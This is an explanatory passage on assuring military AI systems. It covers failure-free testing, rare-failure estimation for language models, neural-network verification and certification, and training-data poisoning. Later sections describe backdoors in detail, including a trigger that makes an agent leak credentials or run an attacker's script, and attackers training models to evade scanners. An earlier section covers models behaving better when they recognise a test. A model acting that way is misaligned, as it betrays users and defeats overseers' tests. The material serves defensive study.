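A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose the commander thinks it equally likely that a serious weakness exists or does not, and that the team would find an existing one 80 per cent of the time. If the team finds nothing, his probability that a weakness exists should fall from 50 to about 17 per cent. If the team would have found it only 10 per cent of the time, his probability should fall only to about 47 per cent, so he learns almost nothing. One way to estimate the team's detection rate is to plant some weaknesses without telling it where and count how many it finds, but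 this only measures how well it finds the kinds of weakness that somebody thought to plant.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated red teaming shows where and how a model fails, but doesn't give the probability of failure under an independently fixed distribution. Several recent methods try to estimate such probabilities for language models, which may answer billions of requests after being tested on a few thousand.

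A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability that each test request produces some unwanted behaviour, even if a single try would almost certainly look harmless. They convert these probabilities to a scale on which, according to extreme value theory, the highest scores should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. They then fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. In tests of whether models would reveal how to make harmful chemicals or biological agents, they used at most 1,000 requests to forecast the probability for the most dangerous request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time.

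A factor of ten either way is a wide margin of error for a safety limit, but it is much better than reporting zero failures. The more serious limitation is that Jones and colleagues assume that requests in testing and in use come from the same distribution, and that attackers do not adapt.

Other researchers use importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common and then corrects the estimate for that change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), they alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produces harmful answers more often. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely it was under the original model relative to the unsafe one. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, where direct sampling would usually produce no harmful answers. Each estimate applies to a single request.

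Eshra and colleagues vary the requests instead and approach the rare event in stages. They generate prompts from a fixed random process, keep those that produce the worst behaviour, search similar prompts for worse behaviour, and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, three stages reach behaviour with a probability of about one in a thousand. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. But the random process strings together tokens (words and pieces of words) in a way no user would, and the estimates changed considerably with a different process. They describe the results as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often the behaviour will occur in use.

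All three methods examine rarer events within a distribution that the tester has chosen. This is valuable for studying accidents and for comparing two versions of a model, but the commander cannot learn from them what happens when an opponent picks a different distribution.

### Systems that can tell a test from real use

A system can behave differently in tests than in use. In 2015 US regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and cut their pollution only during the test. A trained system could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it. Suppose the base's test flights always use the same target drones and a reserved set of radio codes. If the training data include these flights and always mark holding fire as correct, the system may learn to hold its fire whenever it receives one of those codes.

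Language models have even more clues that they are being tested. Their training text can include published tests and discussions of how testers work, and a test scenario may be too neat to seem real. If a model recognises a test and behaves better than it otherwise would, the evidence looks stronger than it is.

If we know how often a model recognises that it is being tested, we can easily calculate how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99 per cent of them. Of three million trials without a failure, only 30,000 are then evidence about real use, and the upper limit on the failure rate in use is one in 10,000 instead of one in a million. If the model recognises every test, the trials provide no evidence about real use. The tester seldom knows the true percentage and cannot reliably find it out by asking the model.

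Testers can at least remove clues that reveal a test. They can build tests from recordings of real use and hide some of them in live operation. They can also train a simple classifier to separate test inputs from real ones. If it succeeds, the system under test could probably tell them apart too, although the classifier's failure does not prove that the system cannot. Eshra and colleagues describe deployment simulation, a related approach at OpenAI that measures a model's behaviour in conversations that resemble real use. It loses precision when the behaviour is very rare, so even realistic tests need large samples.

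### Decisions that come too seldom to test

Some decisions arise very rarely. Suppose a government wants an AI system to decide whether to put its forces on alert after an apparent missile launch, and expects about five such alarms in 30 years. If the system handles all five correctly, the formula for failure-free trials only rules out failure rates above 45 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini use another formula, which assumes no prior knowledge of the system's reliability and puts the expected chance of success after n straight successes at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, the expected chance that the system mishandles the sixth alarm is one in seven. Both formulas treat the alarms as independent, which is optimistic because rivals learn from how the last alarm ended.

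It may not even be clear which decisions were correct. Salako and Muhammad discuss this problem for a monitor that makes a car brake. If the car brakes and nobody gets hurt, that does not show that braking was necessary, so engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. They can do this reasonably well from recordings, because cars move fairly predictably. But if a government puts its forces on alert and its rival backs down, no recording shows what the rival would have done without the alert.

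This leaves simulation, where the government can run as many crises as it likes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, notes that a simulation is only as good as its fidelity and assumptions, while physical tests cover too few scenarios for too short a time. More runs cannot make up for poor fidelity. Let δ be the largest difference between the probability of any event in the simulator and its probability in reality. The real failure rate is then at most the simulated rate plus δ. Three million runs without a failure can show that the simulated rate is below one in a million. But if δ could be as large as one in 100, the government knows only that the real rate is below about one in 100.

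Validating the simulator means finding out how large δ could be. This is ordinary engineering for radar returns, flight times and message delays, which the builders can predict and then check against recordings they did not use to build the simulator. For the rival's behaviour, they have a few historical crises and the judgement of specialists. They can vary their assumptions about the rival's patience or its fear of a first strike, and see whether the system's decision changes. They can also let people who know the rival play its part freely, since a scripted opponent will try only what the script's author thought of. If the developers trained the system in the same simulator, its mistakes about the rival are likely to match the simulator's, and the test will not reveal them.

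The test report can therefore give measured error rates for the sensors and the timings. It can only list the assumptions about the rival under which the system decided well, so that diplomats and intelligence officers can say which they believe.

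## Proving that a neural network keeps to a stated property

An opponent can keep searching for failures after the testers stop, however many trials they have run. Formal verification offers stronger assurance by proving mathematically that a model of the system satisfies a written property for every input in a stated set. If the proof is correct, an opponent confined to that set cannot find an input that breaks the property, however long he searches. For the base commander, this could be worth more than millions of trials without a failure, provided that the set includes everything an opponent can do and the property expresses what the commander wants.

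A verification problem consists of a trained network, a set of inputs and a property that the outputs must have. A program called a verifier looks for a counterexample, an input in the set whose output breaks the property. The verifier finds one, proves that there is none, or runs out of time. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A proof is harder to produce because the verifier usually has to reason about infinitely many inputs at once.

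### A proof by hand

Take a network with one input x, which lies between −1 and 1, and two neurons, a and b:

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(2x − 1), score = a − b.

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose x is the scaled speed of a type of aircraft that the base must never engage, and the base fires when the network's score reaches 0.6. The property to prove is that the score stays below 0.6 for every x from −1 to 1. This holds because the score peaks at 0.5 when x is 0.5 and then falls back to zero.

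The simplest method, interval bounds, works out the lowest and highest value of each quantity in turn. Since x lies between −1 and 1, a lies between 0 and 1. The quantity 2x − 1 lies between −3 and 1, so b also lies between 0 and 1. The score therefore lies between −1 and 1. The upper bound of 1 is above 0.6, so it does not prove the property. The bound is loose because it combines a = 1, which requires x = 1, with b = 0, which requires x to be 0.5 or less. No single x meets both conditions, but the method does not account for the two neurons sharing an input. In a deep network, the bounds usually get looser from layer to layer.

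Linear relaxation preserves some of the connection by bounding each neuron with straight lines in x. Over this range, a is never above the line (x + 1)/2, which joins its values at the two ends. And b is never below (2x − 1)/4, because ReLU(z) is always at least a quarter of z. Subtracting one line from the other gives

score ≤ (x + 1)/2 − (2x − 1)/4 = 0.75.

Any fraction from 0 to 1 would have given a valid lower line for b, but a quarter gives the best bound here. A fraction of 0 gives a bound of 1, no better than the intervals gave, and a fraction of 1 gives a bound of 3. The leading tools adjust these fractions automatically.

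A bound of 0.75 is still too high, so the verifier splits the problem into cases, a technique called branch and bound. If x is between −1 and 0, both neurons output zero and the score is 0. If x is between 0 and 1, a is exactly x, so only b needs a linear bound. This time the verifier uses (2x − 1)/2 as the lower bound on b, so the score is at most x − (2x − 1)/2 = 0.5. The score is below 0.6 in both cases, which completes the proof.

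Given enough time, splitting can settle any question of this kind about a ReLU network, because the network becomes linear once the verifier has fixed each neuron as on or off. But n neurons can produce up to 2^n cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 neurons, so a practical verifier needs bounds tight enough to rule out huge groups of cases at once.

### ACAS Xu

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied this kind of proof to prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks were meant to replace a lookup table that needed too much memory for the aircraft's computers. Each of the 45 networks has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the relative position, headings and speeds of two aircraft. Each network scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory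 with the lowest score.

A pilot could understand the properties. One requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This property covers a whole region of possible encounters, whereas a test would cover one at a time.

Katz and colleagues extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to handle neurons that switch on and off. They proved that verifying properties of such networks is NP-complete in general, so nobody expects to find a method that is fast on every network. Their checks took between seconds and days, and some did not finish.

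Tools have improved greatly since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on a contest that includes 186 problems about the ACAS Xu networks, with four properties checked on all 45 networks and six checked on one network each. Three tools solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved that the property held in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47, about a quarter of the total. Each counterexample gives engineers a specific encounter to examine.

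### What verifiers can handle now

Researchers have held the competition every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. In 2026, 13 tools competed on 3,373 problems in the main track, with time limits from 20 seconds to about 20 minutes per problem. The smallest networks had about 100 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the largest had 138 million.

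Many of the problems concern local robustness, which means that the network's answer for a given image stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount. Others involve checking whether a network's prediction of an aircraft part's remaining life stays within an expected range, or whether a learned plan for a power grid keeps any overload within a tolerance. Some concern controllers for drones and other moving machines.

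The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94 per cent of the main-track problems. That figure is inflated because nearly a third of the problems concern small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and both leading tools solved all of these. The median tool solved 53 per cent, although several tools skipped types of problem they could not handle. α,β-CROWN also won in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), so its results on selected problems give a rough idea of progress.

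| Network | Parameters | Time limit per problem, 2026 | Solved by the winner, 2025 | Solved by the winner, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 100% | 100% |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 64.5% | 80% |
| Image classifier, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 62.5% | 61.5% |
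| Large image classifier | 138 million | about 20 minutes | 100% | 100% |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The network with 138 million parameters has only 18 problems, and some of those allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. Large language models are also transformers, and they have billions of parameters.

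Developers can make verification easier by training a network to have tight bounds, but this reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained this way. One classifies 85 per cent of small colour photographs correctly, but is both correct and provably robust on only 60 per cent, even when an attacker can change each colour value by at most 2 steps out of 255. For networks trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, accuracy falls to about 58 per cent and provable accuracy to 35 per cent. The verifier also failed to reach an answer on 5 per cent of the 60,000 problems, and on 14 per cent for the worst network, even with 1,000 seconds per image.

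### When verifiers are wrong

A verifier can itself have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. One newcomer gave 955 such answers, many of them because of a last-minute bug in how it handled counterexamples. NeuralSAT, the runner-up in 2025, gave 94. The winner gave one, on a set of problems in which the designers had hidden hard-to-find counterexamples.

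The true number of false proofs is probably higher than these counts. When two tools disagree, the organisers require the one that claims a violation to prove it, since it can produce a counterexample for them to check. They therefore usually penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

In 2026 a tool called ACT reported proving all 200 of the vision transformer problems, while the overall winner reported proving 123. The set's designers had removed most of the images on which an attack succeeds, so few of the problems could expose a false proof. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other sets. It may have a better method for transformers, or some of its proofs may be false, and the scores do not show which.

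Something similar happened in 2025 on 200 problems about image classifiers. The tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of them, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29. At least 19 of the 200 problems must therefore have received both a proof and a counterexample, and under the strict scoring rule the organisers credited both. When they rescored the results and allowed a rounding error of one millionth in the counterexamples, 19 of NNV's proofs were counted as errors, and NNV fell from first place on that set to last.

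Kaulen and colleagues introduced the tolerance because computers round numbers, so the same input could break a property on one processor but not on another. For 2026 the organisers fixed a reference computing environment, and a counterexample refutes a proof only if it breaks the property exactly in that environment. This makes the scoring repeatable, but the network may behave differently on the processor beside the base commander's radar. He needs a proof that allows for that processor's rounding, or a safety margin large enough to cover it.

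Checking proofs independently would help more. The organisers' long-term goal is for each tool to produce its proof in a form that a separate program can check. This matters more now that AI can write verifiers. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, was built in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers counted none of its main-track answers as wrong, which is impressive, but there would be better reason to trust it if its proofs had passed a small checker that people had examined line by line.

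### Proofs about a moving system

The ACAS Xu proofs establish what advice a network gives at one moment. Whether the aircraft then avoid a collision depends on how they move and what the network advises next. To prove that they avoid one, a verifier has to analyse the closed loop, in which the network's output changes the physical situation and the new situation becomes the network's next input.

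The verifier starts with a set of possible states, such as all positions and speeds within some range. It bounds the commands the network could give in those states, then uses a model of the physics to bound the states that could follow. It repeats this for the whole period of interest and checks that none of the resulting sets includes a collision.

Loose bounds do more damage here because they accumulate. Suppose a camera mount is following a drone with an error of up to 1 degree either way, and at each step a network turns the mount to remove half the error. After ten steps the error is at most about a thousandth of a degree. A verifier that uses plain intervals records only that the error is between −1 and 1 degree and the turn between −0.5 and 0.5. It doesn't record that the turn always opposes the error, so it has to allow for an error of up to 1.5 degrees after one step and 58 degrees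 after ten. Better tools use shapes that record which quantities vary together, such as the zonotope, which resembles a box with slanted sides.

A proof can also cover unlimited time if the engineers find a set of safe states that the system never leaves. The verifier then only has to show that every state in the set leads to a state in the same set. One group of problems in the 2026 competition concerns proofs of this kind for control tasks described by two to six numbers. Three tools solved all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. In another group, about the stability of a drone's controller, two tools solved all 80 problems and the next best solved nine.

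To make the drone problems manageable, their designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them. The proofs therefore hold for the imitated motion. Applying them to a real drone requires a bound on how much its motion differs from the imitation, just as a simulated failure rate requires a bound on the simulator's error. An opponent can increase that difference by adding weight to the drone or damaging a rotor.

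### Randomized smoothing for larger networks

Randomized smoothing gives a certificate, a guarantee that no attack within a stated size changes the output. It treats the network as a black box, so it works on networks too large for branch and bound to finish in time. The system makes many copies of the input and adds independent Gaussian noise, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to each value in each copy. It then runs the network on every copy and gives the most common answer.

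Suppose the network answers "airliner" on a proportion p of the noisy copies, where p is more than half. An attacker shifts the original image by a distance r, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This moves the cloud of noisy copies by r, but most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the proportion of "airliner" answers cannot change much.

To find the worst case, consider every possible network that answers "airliner" on a proportion p of the original cloud. The attacker would do best against one whose "airliner" region ends at a flat boundary at right angles to his shift, because the shift then carries as many copies as possible across the boundary. Let Φ be the function that gives the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from the centre of the original cloud, and after the shift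 the proportion of "airliner" answers is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This stays above one half as long as r is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 1.16. Every other network loses fewer "airliner" answers than this worst case, so the certificate holds for any network, even against an attacker who knows everything about it.

A distance of 1.16 is small for a colour image with 150,528 values, each scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker who spreads the change evenly can alter each value by only 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual 255-step scale. A small sticker that changes 100 values by 0.5 each produces a distance of 5, far outside the certificate.

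The system also has to estimate p by running the network. If n noisy copies all give the same answer, the formula from failure-free testing shows with 95 per cent confidence that p is at least 0.05^(1/n). Showing that p is at least 0.99 takes 299 unanimous copies. Doubling R to 2.33 with the same noise would require p to be about 0.999998, which takes 1.8 million unanimous copies to show. If each run takes a tenth of a second, even 299 runs in sequence take about half a minute, and a missile may hit the base before then. The base could run the copies in parallel, but it would need more computers.

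Stronger noise also increases R, but it hides the object, so p falls. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the formula for R in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* and certified correct answers on 49 per cent of a standard set of photographs against changes of up to 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) raised this to 71 per cent in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification. The remaining 29 per cent have no such guarantee, because the answer is wrong or the certificate is too small.

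### Certificates for policies that act over many steps

A policy is a rule that chooses an action at each step. Developers often train one by reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Each action affects the input the system receives next. Certifying each action separately therefore helps little, because one changed action can lead to situations the certificates don't cover.

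Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the total reward instead. The system adds noise to every observation. The attacker has a budget B for the whole episode, measured as the square root of the sum of all his squared changes, and he can choose each change after seeing what happened before. Suppose the total reward reaches some level with probability p when nobody attacks. Kumar and colleagues proved that it still does so under attack with probability at least

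Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

This has the same form as the expression for a single image. With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the guaranteed probability is 91 per cent for a budget of 0.5 and 50 per cent for a budget of 1.16. Repeating the calculation for every level of reward gives a lower bound on the average total reward.

An attacker who spreads a budget of 0.5 evenly over 100 steps can change each observation by only 0.05, so the guarantee for a long engagement covers only very small changes at each step. The guarantee also depends on how the designers score the outcome. If shooting down an airliner reduces the total reward only as much as missing three drones, the policy can shoot down the airliner and still stay above the certified level. A commander who cares about one kind of error should define the reward so that a single such error brings the total below that level.

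### What the proof leaves out

Each of these methods proves only the property it is given, for a chosen set of inputs or attack sizes. The property is hardest to write for perception, which has no exact specification, so engineers instead require local robustness around images that people have labelled correctly.

This substitute, local robustness, offers no protection against an inflatable decoy. A photograph of a good decoy looks like a photograph of a real launcher, and a network with perfect local robustness will call it a launcher under every small change to the pixels. The proof is correct even though the classification is wrong. Robustness also makes the decoy more reliable for the opponent, since dust or bad light will not expose it.

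A certificate against altered inputs also does not protect against staged events, such as the jammed airliner, because the radar reports the airliner's true position and speed. The certificate might even guarantee that the system fires, if the airliner's track is close enough to one that the training data label as hostile.

Designers can write better properties for perception by putting an image generator in front of the network. One set of competition problems does this for a controller that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. The verifier works with the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings, which the generator turns into images. Engineers can then state the property in terms of the aircraft's position. Nine tools solved all 60 problems. But the proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. If someone paints a false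 centre line on the taxiway, the camera may capture an image that no setting of those four numbers would create.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that such proofs are difficult because safety requirements concern objects, distances and rules, while a perception network works with pixels. They add that proving a property of a model gives practical assurance only if someone connects that property to what the whole system has to do.

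The base could test its specification by giving it to the red team and asking for an attack that falls outside it, such as the decoy or the jammed airliner. For each such attack, the engineers would need either to extend the property or to record in the assurance case that the proof does not cover attacks of that kind. Certificates against poisoned training data need the same test, because they too assume a limit on what the attacker changes.

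### Small components with clear specifications

Proof is still useful because designers can choose where to apply it. Zheng and colleagues argue that verifying large, open-ended models directly poses severe problems of scale and specification. They propose having such models produce an explicit description of the scene, and using formal proof only for the smaller components that act on that description. Their paper is a research agenda, so it does not show how well the whole arrangement works, but the competition results support using proof for small components.

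At the base, a large perception network could describe each object in a few numbers, such as its position, speed, size and reply to a radio challenge, and pass them to a small decision network about the size of those in ACAS Xu. The engineers could then write a property such as "never fire at an object that is moving away, whatever its size or reply". A verifier could probably prove the property in minutes or, if it were false, produce an exact counterexample. After each retraining, the engineers could repeat the proof overnight, whereas random testing would need another 3 million clean trials. Engineers can apply similar proofs to simple monitors and fallbacks that limit a larger system.

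The proof about the decision network assumes that the numbers this network receives from the perception network are close enough to the truth. Zheng and colleagues suggest writing this assumption into a contract between the two networks, which would state how large the errors may be and when the perception network must report "unknown". An opponent could still cause larger errors, but engineers can use the contract to decide what to check while the system runs.

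Even when the numbers are accurate, the commander has to decide which rule he wants. He could protect the jammed airliner by requiring human approval before the system fires at any object with an airliner's size and speed. A verifier could prove this property, which is short and involves only a few numbers. The same proof would also guarantee that the system waits for human approval before firing at a bomber of that size approaching at an airliner's speed.

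## Checking for poisoned training data and backdoors

A proof about the base's small decision network holds no matter who trained it. No such proof covers the much larger perception network, and someone may have tampered with that network before the base tested it. One form of tampering is to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An opponent who attacks a finished model has to search for an input that makes it fail, whereas one who plants a backdoor creates that input and can save it until it is needed.

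### How a backdoor gets in and stays hidden

Developers usually train on public data, start from a base model that someone else released, and use other people's software. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which describes a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, considers it impractical for any single organisation to vet all of this. An opponent could add altered examples to a public dataset, release a tampered base model, slip a change into an update after the buyer has approved the first version, or corrupt a tool such as the program that labels images. An insider could do any of these more easily.

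*SilentCall* (2026) tampered with an AI agent whose weights were public by training it further on pairs of conversations. The two conversations in a pair were identical, except that one carried a date in 2026 and ended with an extra action that sent out login credentials. The resulting agent leaks credentials only when its instructions give the year as 2026, so tests with an earlier date would not have revealed the problem.

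Suppose a contractor adds a few hundred pictures of drones with three yellow stripes on the wing to the base's training data and labels them "bird". The network learns to label striped drones as birds. Later training on clean pictures may do little to correct this, because none of them shows a striped drone. No striped drone appears in the acceptance tests either, so the network gets a normal score. Years later, the opponent paints stripes on a drone and sends it in. The stripe trigger has almost no probability under the operational profile P, so P(F) stays tiny even if the network fails on every striped drone.

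### How much poison it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a language model's training data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

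Models of every size trained with 250 poisoned documents produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. A hundred documents were not enough. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of their training text, but this did not protect them. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success, even when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

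A backdoor that makes a model output gibberish is mostly a nuisance, and Anthropic limits the main finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. Souly and colleagues did not test whether such a backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, or whether more complex behaviours, such as an agent taking malicious actions, take more poisoned documents to implant.

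In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of poisoned web text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website, and the attacker could change the script at any time. When poison made up 0.1 per cent of the text, the largest agent issued this command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of the test prompts, compared with 13.1 per cent for the smallest.

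The trigger in these tests was any file path containing the word "anthropic", so it could come from the victim's own computer. The largest agent's figure fell to 10.5 per cent when the trigger was instead a rare string of symbols that the attacker had to place where the agent would read it. Poisoned documents that stated the rule as a fact, for instance in a note about a software change, worked far better than imitation transcripts of an agent obeying it. The transcripts reached only 3.2 per cent with the file-path trigger.

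The figure of 250 documents does not apply to this attack. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, 0.1 per cent of the text came to about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare string, the agent issued the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts. General benchmark scores did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent, against 58.3 per cent for a clean one.

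Later training sometimes removes a backdoor, but developers cannot rely on it to do so. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. When Hu and colleagues used the same kind of training, their backdoor's success rate fell only from 92.0 to 91.3 per cent.

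### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors cannot be found by any practical search. They imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details.

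One of their constructions works on any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a hidden check to the model, which changes its answer if details such as the last digits of the loan amount form a valid signature. A tester who can only submit applications and see the answers would have to forge a signature to find an application on which the original and backdoored models differ. Even after seeing several applications that trigger the backdoor, the tester cannot make a new one. The proof assumes that the signatures are secure, an assumption that much of internet security already relies on.

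Someone who can read the model's weights might notice the signature check, so Goldwasser and colleagues devised another backdoor that stays hidden even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. To plant it, the company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The proof that it stays hidden covers only two simple kinds of model built on random features, one of them a ReLU network with a single hidden layer. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or, for the ReLU network, find a hidden cluster in a large random network of linked points. Most cryptographers believe such assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

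If the buyer does not trust whoever trained a model, an inspection that finds nothing cannot prove that the model has no backdoor. Inspection can still catch backdoors planted by less skilful attackers, and the proof about hidden weights does not cover today's deep networks. Formal proofs also remain useful, because no trigger among the inputs they cover can break the proved property.

An attacker who can only poison data has less power than one who controls the training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. Because the model learned from those examples which inputs are triggers, a defender with full access to the model and an equal number of labelled examples could repeat the training and learn the same rule. Before an attack, however, the defender usually has no examples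 of the trigger. Kaneko's theorem concerns reconstructing a backdoor and does not guarantee that anyone will notice it.

### Checking the data and the build

Records of data origin show where each training file came from and who handled it. They can include a fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* counts such records as assurance evidence. A reviewer can use them to exclude suppliers they distrust or, after an attack, to find every model trained on a suspect file.

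These records do not show that a file's contents are harmless, and harmful contents are hard to filter out. A filter that removed 99 per cent of Hu and colleagues' 500,000 poisoned documents would leave 5,000, twice the 2,500 that still had some effect. Removing even that many would be difficult because the documents read like ordinary technical notes.

In a signed build, the developer signs the finished model and the buyer checks the signature on delivery. The check detects tampering during delivery, but not anything that happened before the developer signed. The signature should cover both the weights and the instructions packaged with them.

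Reproducible training lets an independent team repeat the training from the recorded data, code and random numbers, and check that it gets the same model. A match shows that nobody altered the model outside the recorded procedure. Poisoned data will pass this check, because repeating the training plants the same backdoor. Tampered random numbers will pass it too, so Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply them or that several parties generate them together. Repeating the training takes little compute for a decision network with 13,000 parameters, but for a leading language model it would mean paying for the training twice.

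### Scanning the finished model

The TrojAI programme measured how well scanners could separate clean models from ones its testers had poisoned. The usual score, called AUC, is the chance that a scanner rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The programme settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, and works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that produces the same wrong answer on many examples, since such a change may be a planted trigger. The best inversion scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.93 in the rounds on image classifiers, and reached 1.00 on language models.

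That perfect score came from tests on backdoors that worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When testers ran the four best scanners on 12 language models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely and the worst was close to guessing. An attacker who can try a trigger many times may settle for a less reliable backdoor. The scanners also raised false alarms over shortcuts that models had learned by themselves, such as associating cows with grass. These alarms deserve attention because an opponent can exploit such shortcuts too. Reese and colleagues warn that even when a scanner finds a backdoor, nobody can be certain of having removed it completely.

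A scanner from Microsoft relies on the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training text. It tries to extract poisoned examples from the model, looks for repeated fragments and tests them as triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models, or 88 per cent, with no false alarms on 13 clean ones. By the formula for failure-free trials, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21 per cent, because only 13 clean models were tested. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked the scanner's premise on a different backdoor, concerning Harry Potter, and found that only one of 512 texts generated by the model was related to it.

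Suppose a buyer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a model has a backdoor. If a scanner detects 88 per cent of backdoors and raises no false alarms, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1.3 per cent. If the attacker has designed the backdoor to evade the scanner, the chance stays at about 10 per cent. Such evasion is a realistic worry. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a scanner that reads only a model's weights. The scanner identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker trained the model to keep the scanner's statistic low, the scanner failed on both backdoors tested, and both still worked every time.

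Interpretability checks examine a model's internal activity. In TrojAI, simple classifiers trained on this activity recognised triggered inputs with an average AUC of 0.935. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation of triggered and normal inputs in models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. But the internal features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, so removing them might leave the behaviour in place.

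In both experiments, the researchers already knew the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites another experiment in which classifiers trained without the trigger scored above 0.99, though on models backdoored for that experiment. Auditing an unfamiliar model is harder. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, for testing scanners that have access to a model's weights but not its training data.

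### Partition voting

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a way to certify a classifier's predictions against poisoned data without identifying the poisoned examples. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of, say, 100 groups, using only the contents of that example. The developers train a separate classifier on each group, and the system gives the answer with the most votes. Adding or removing one example affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

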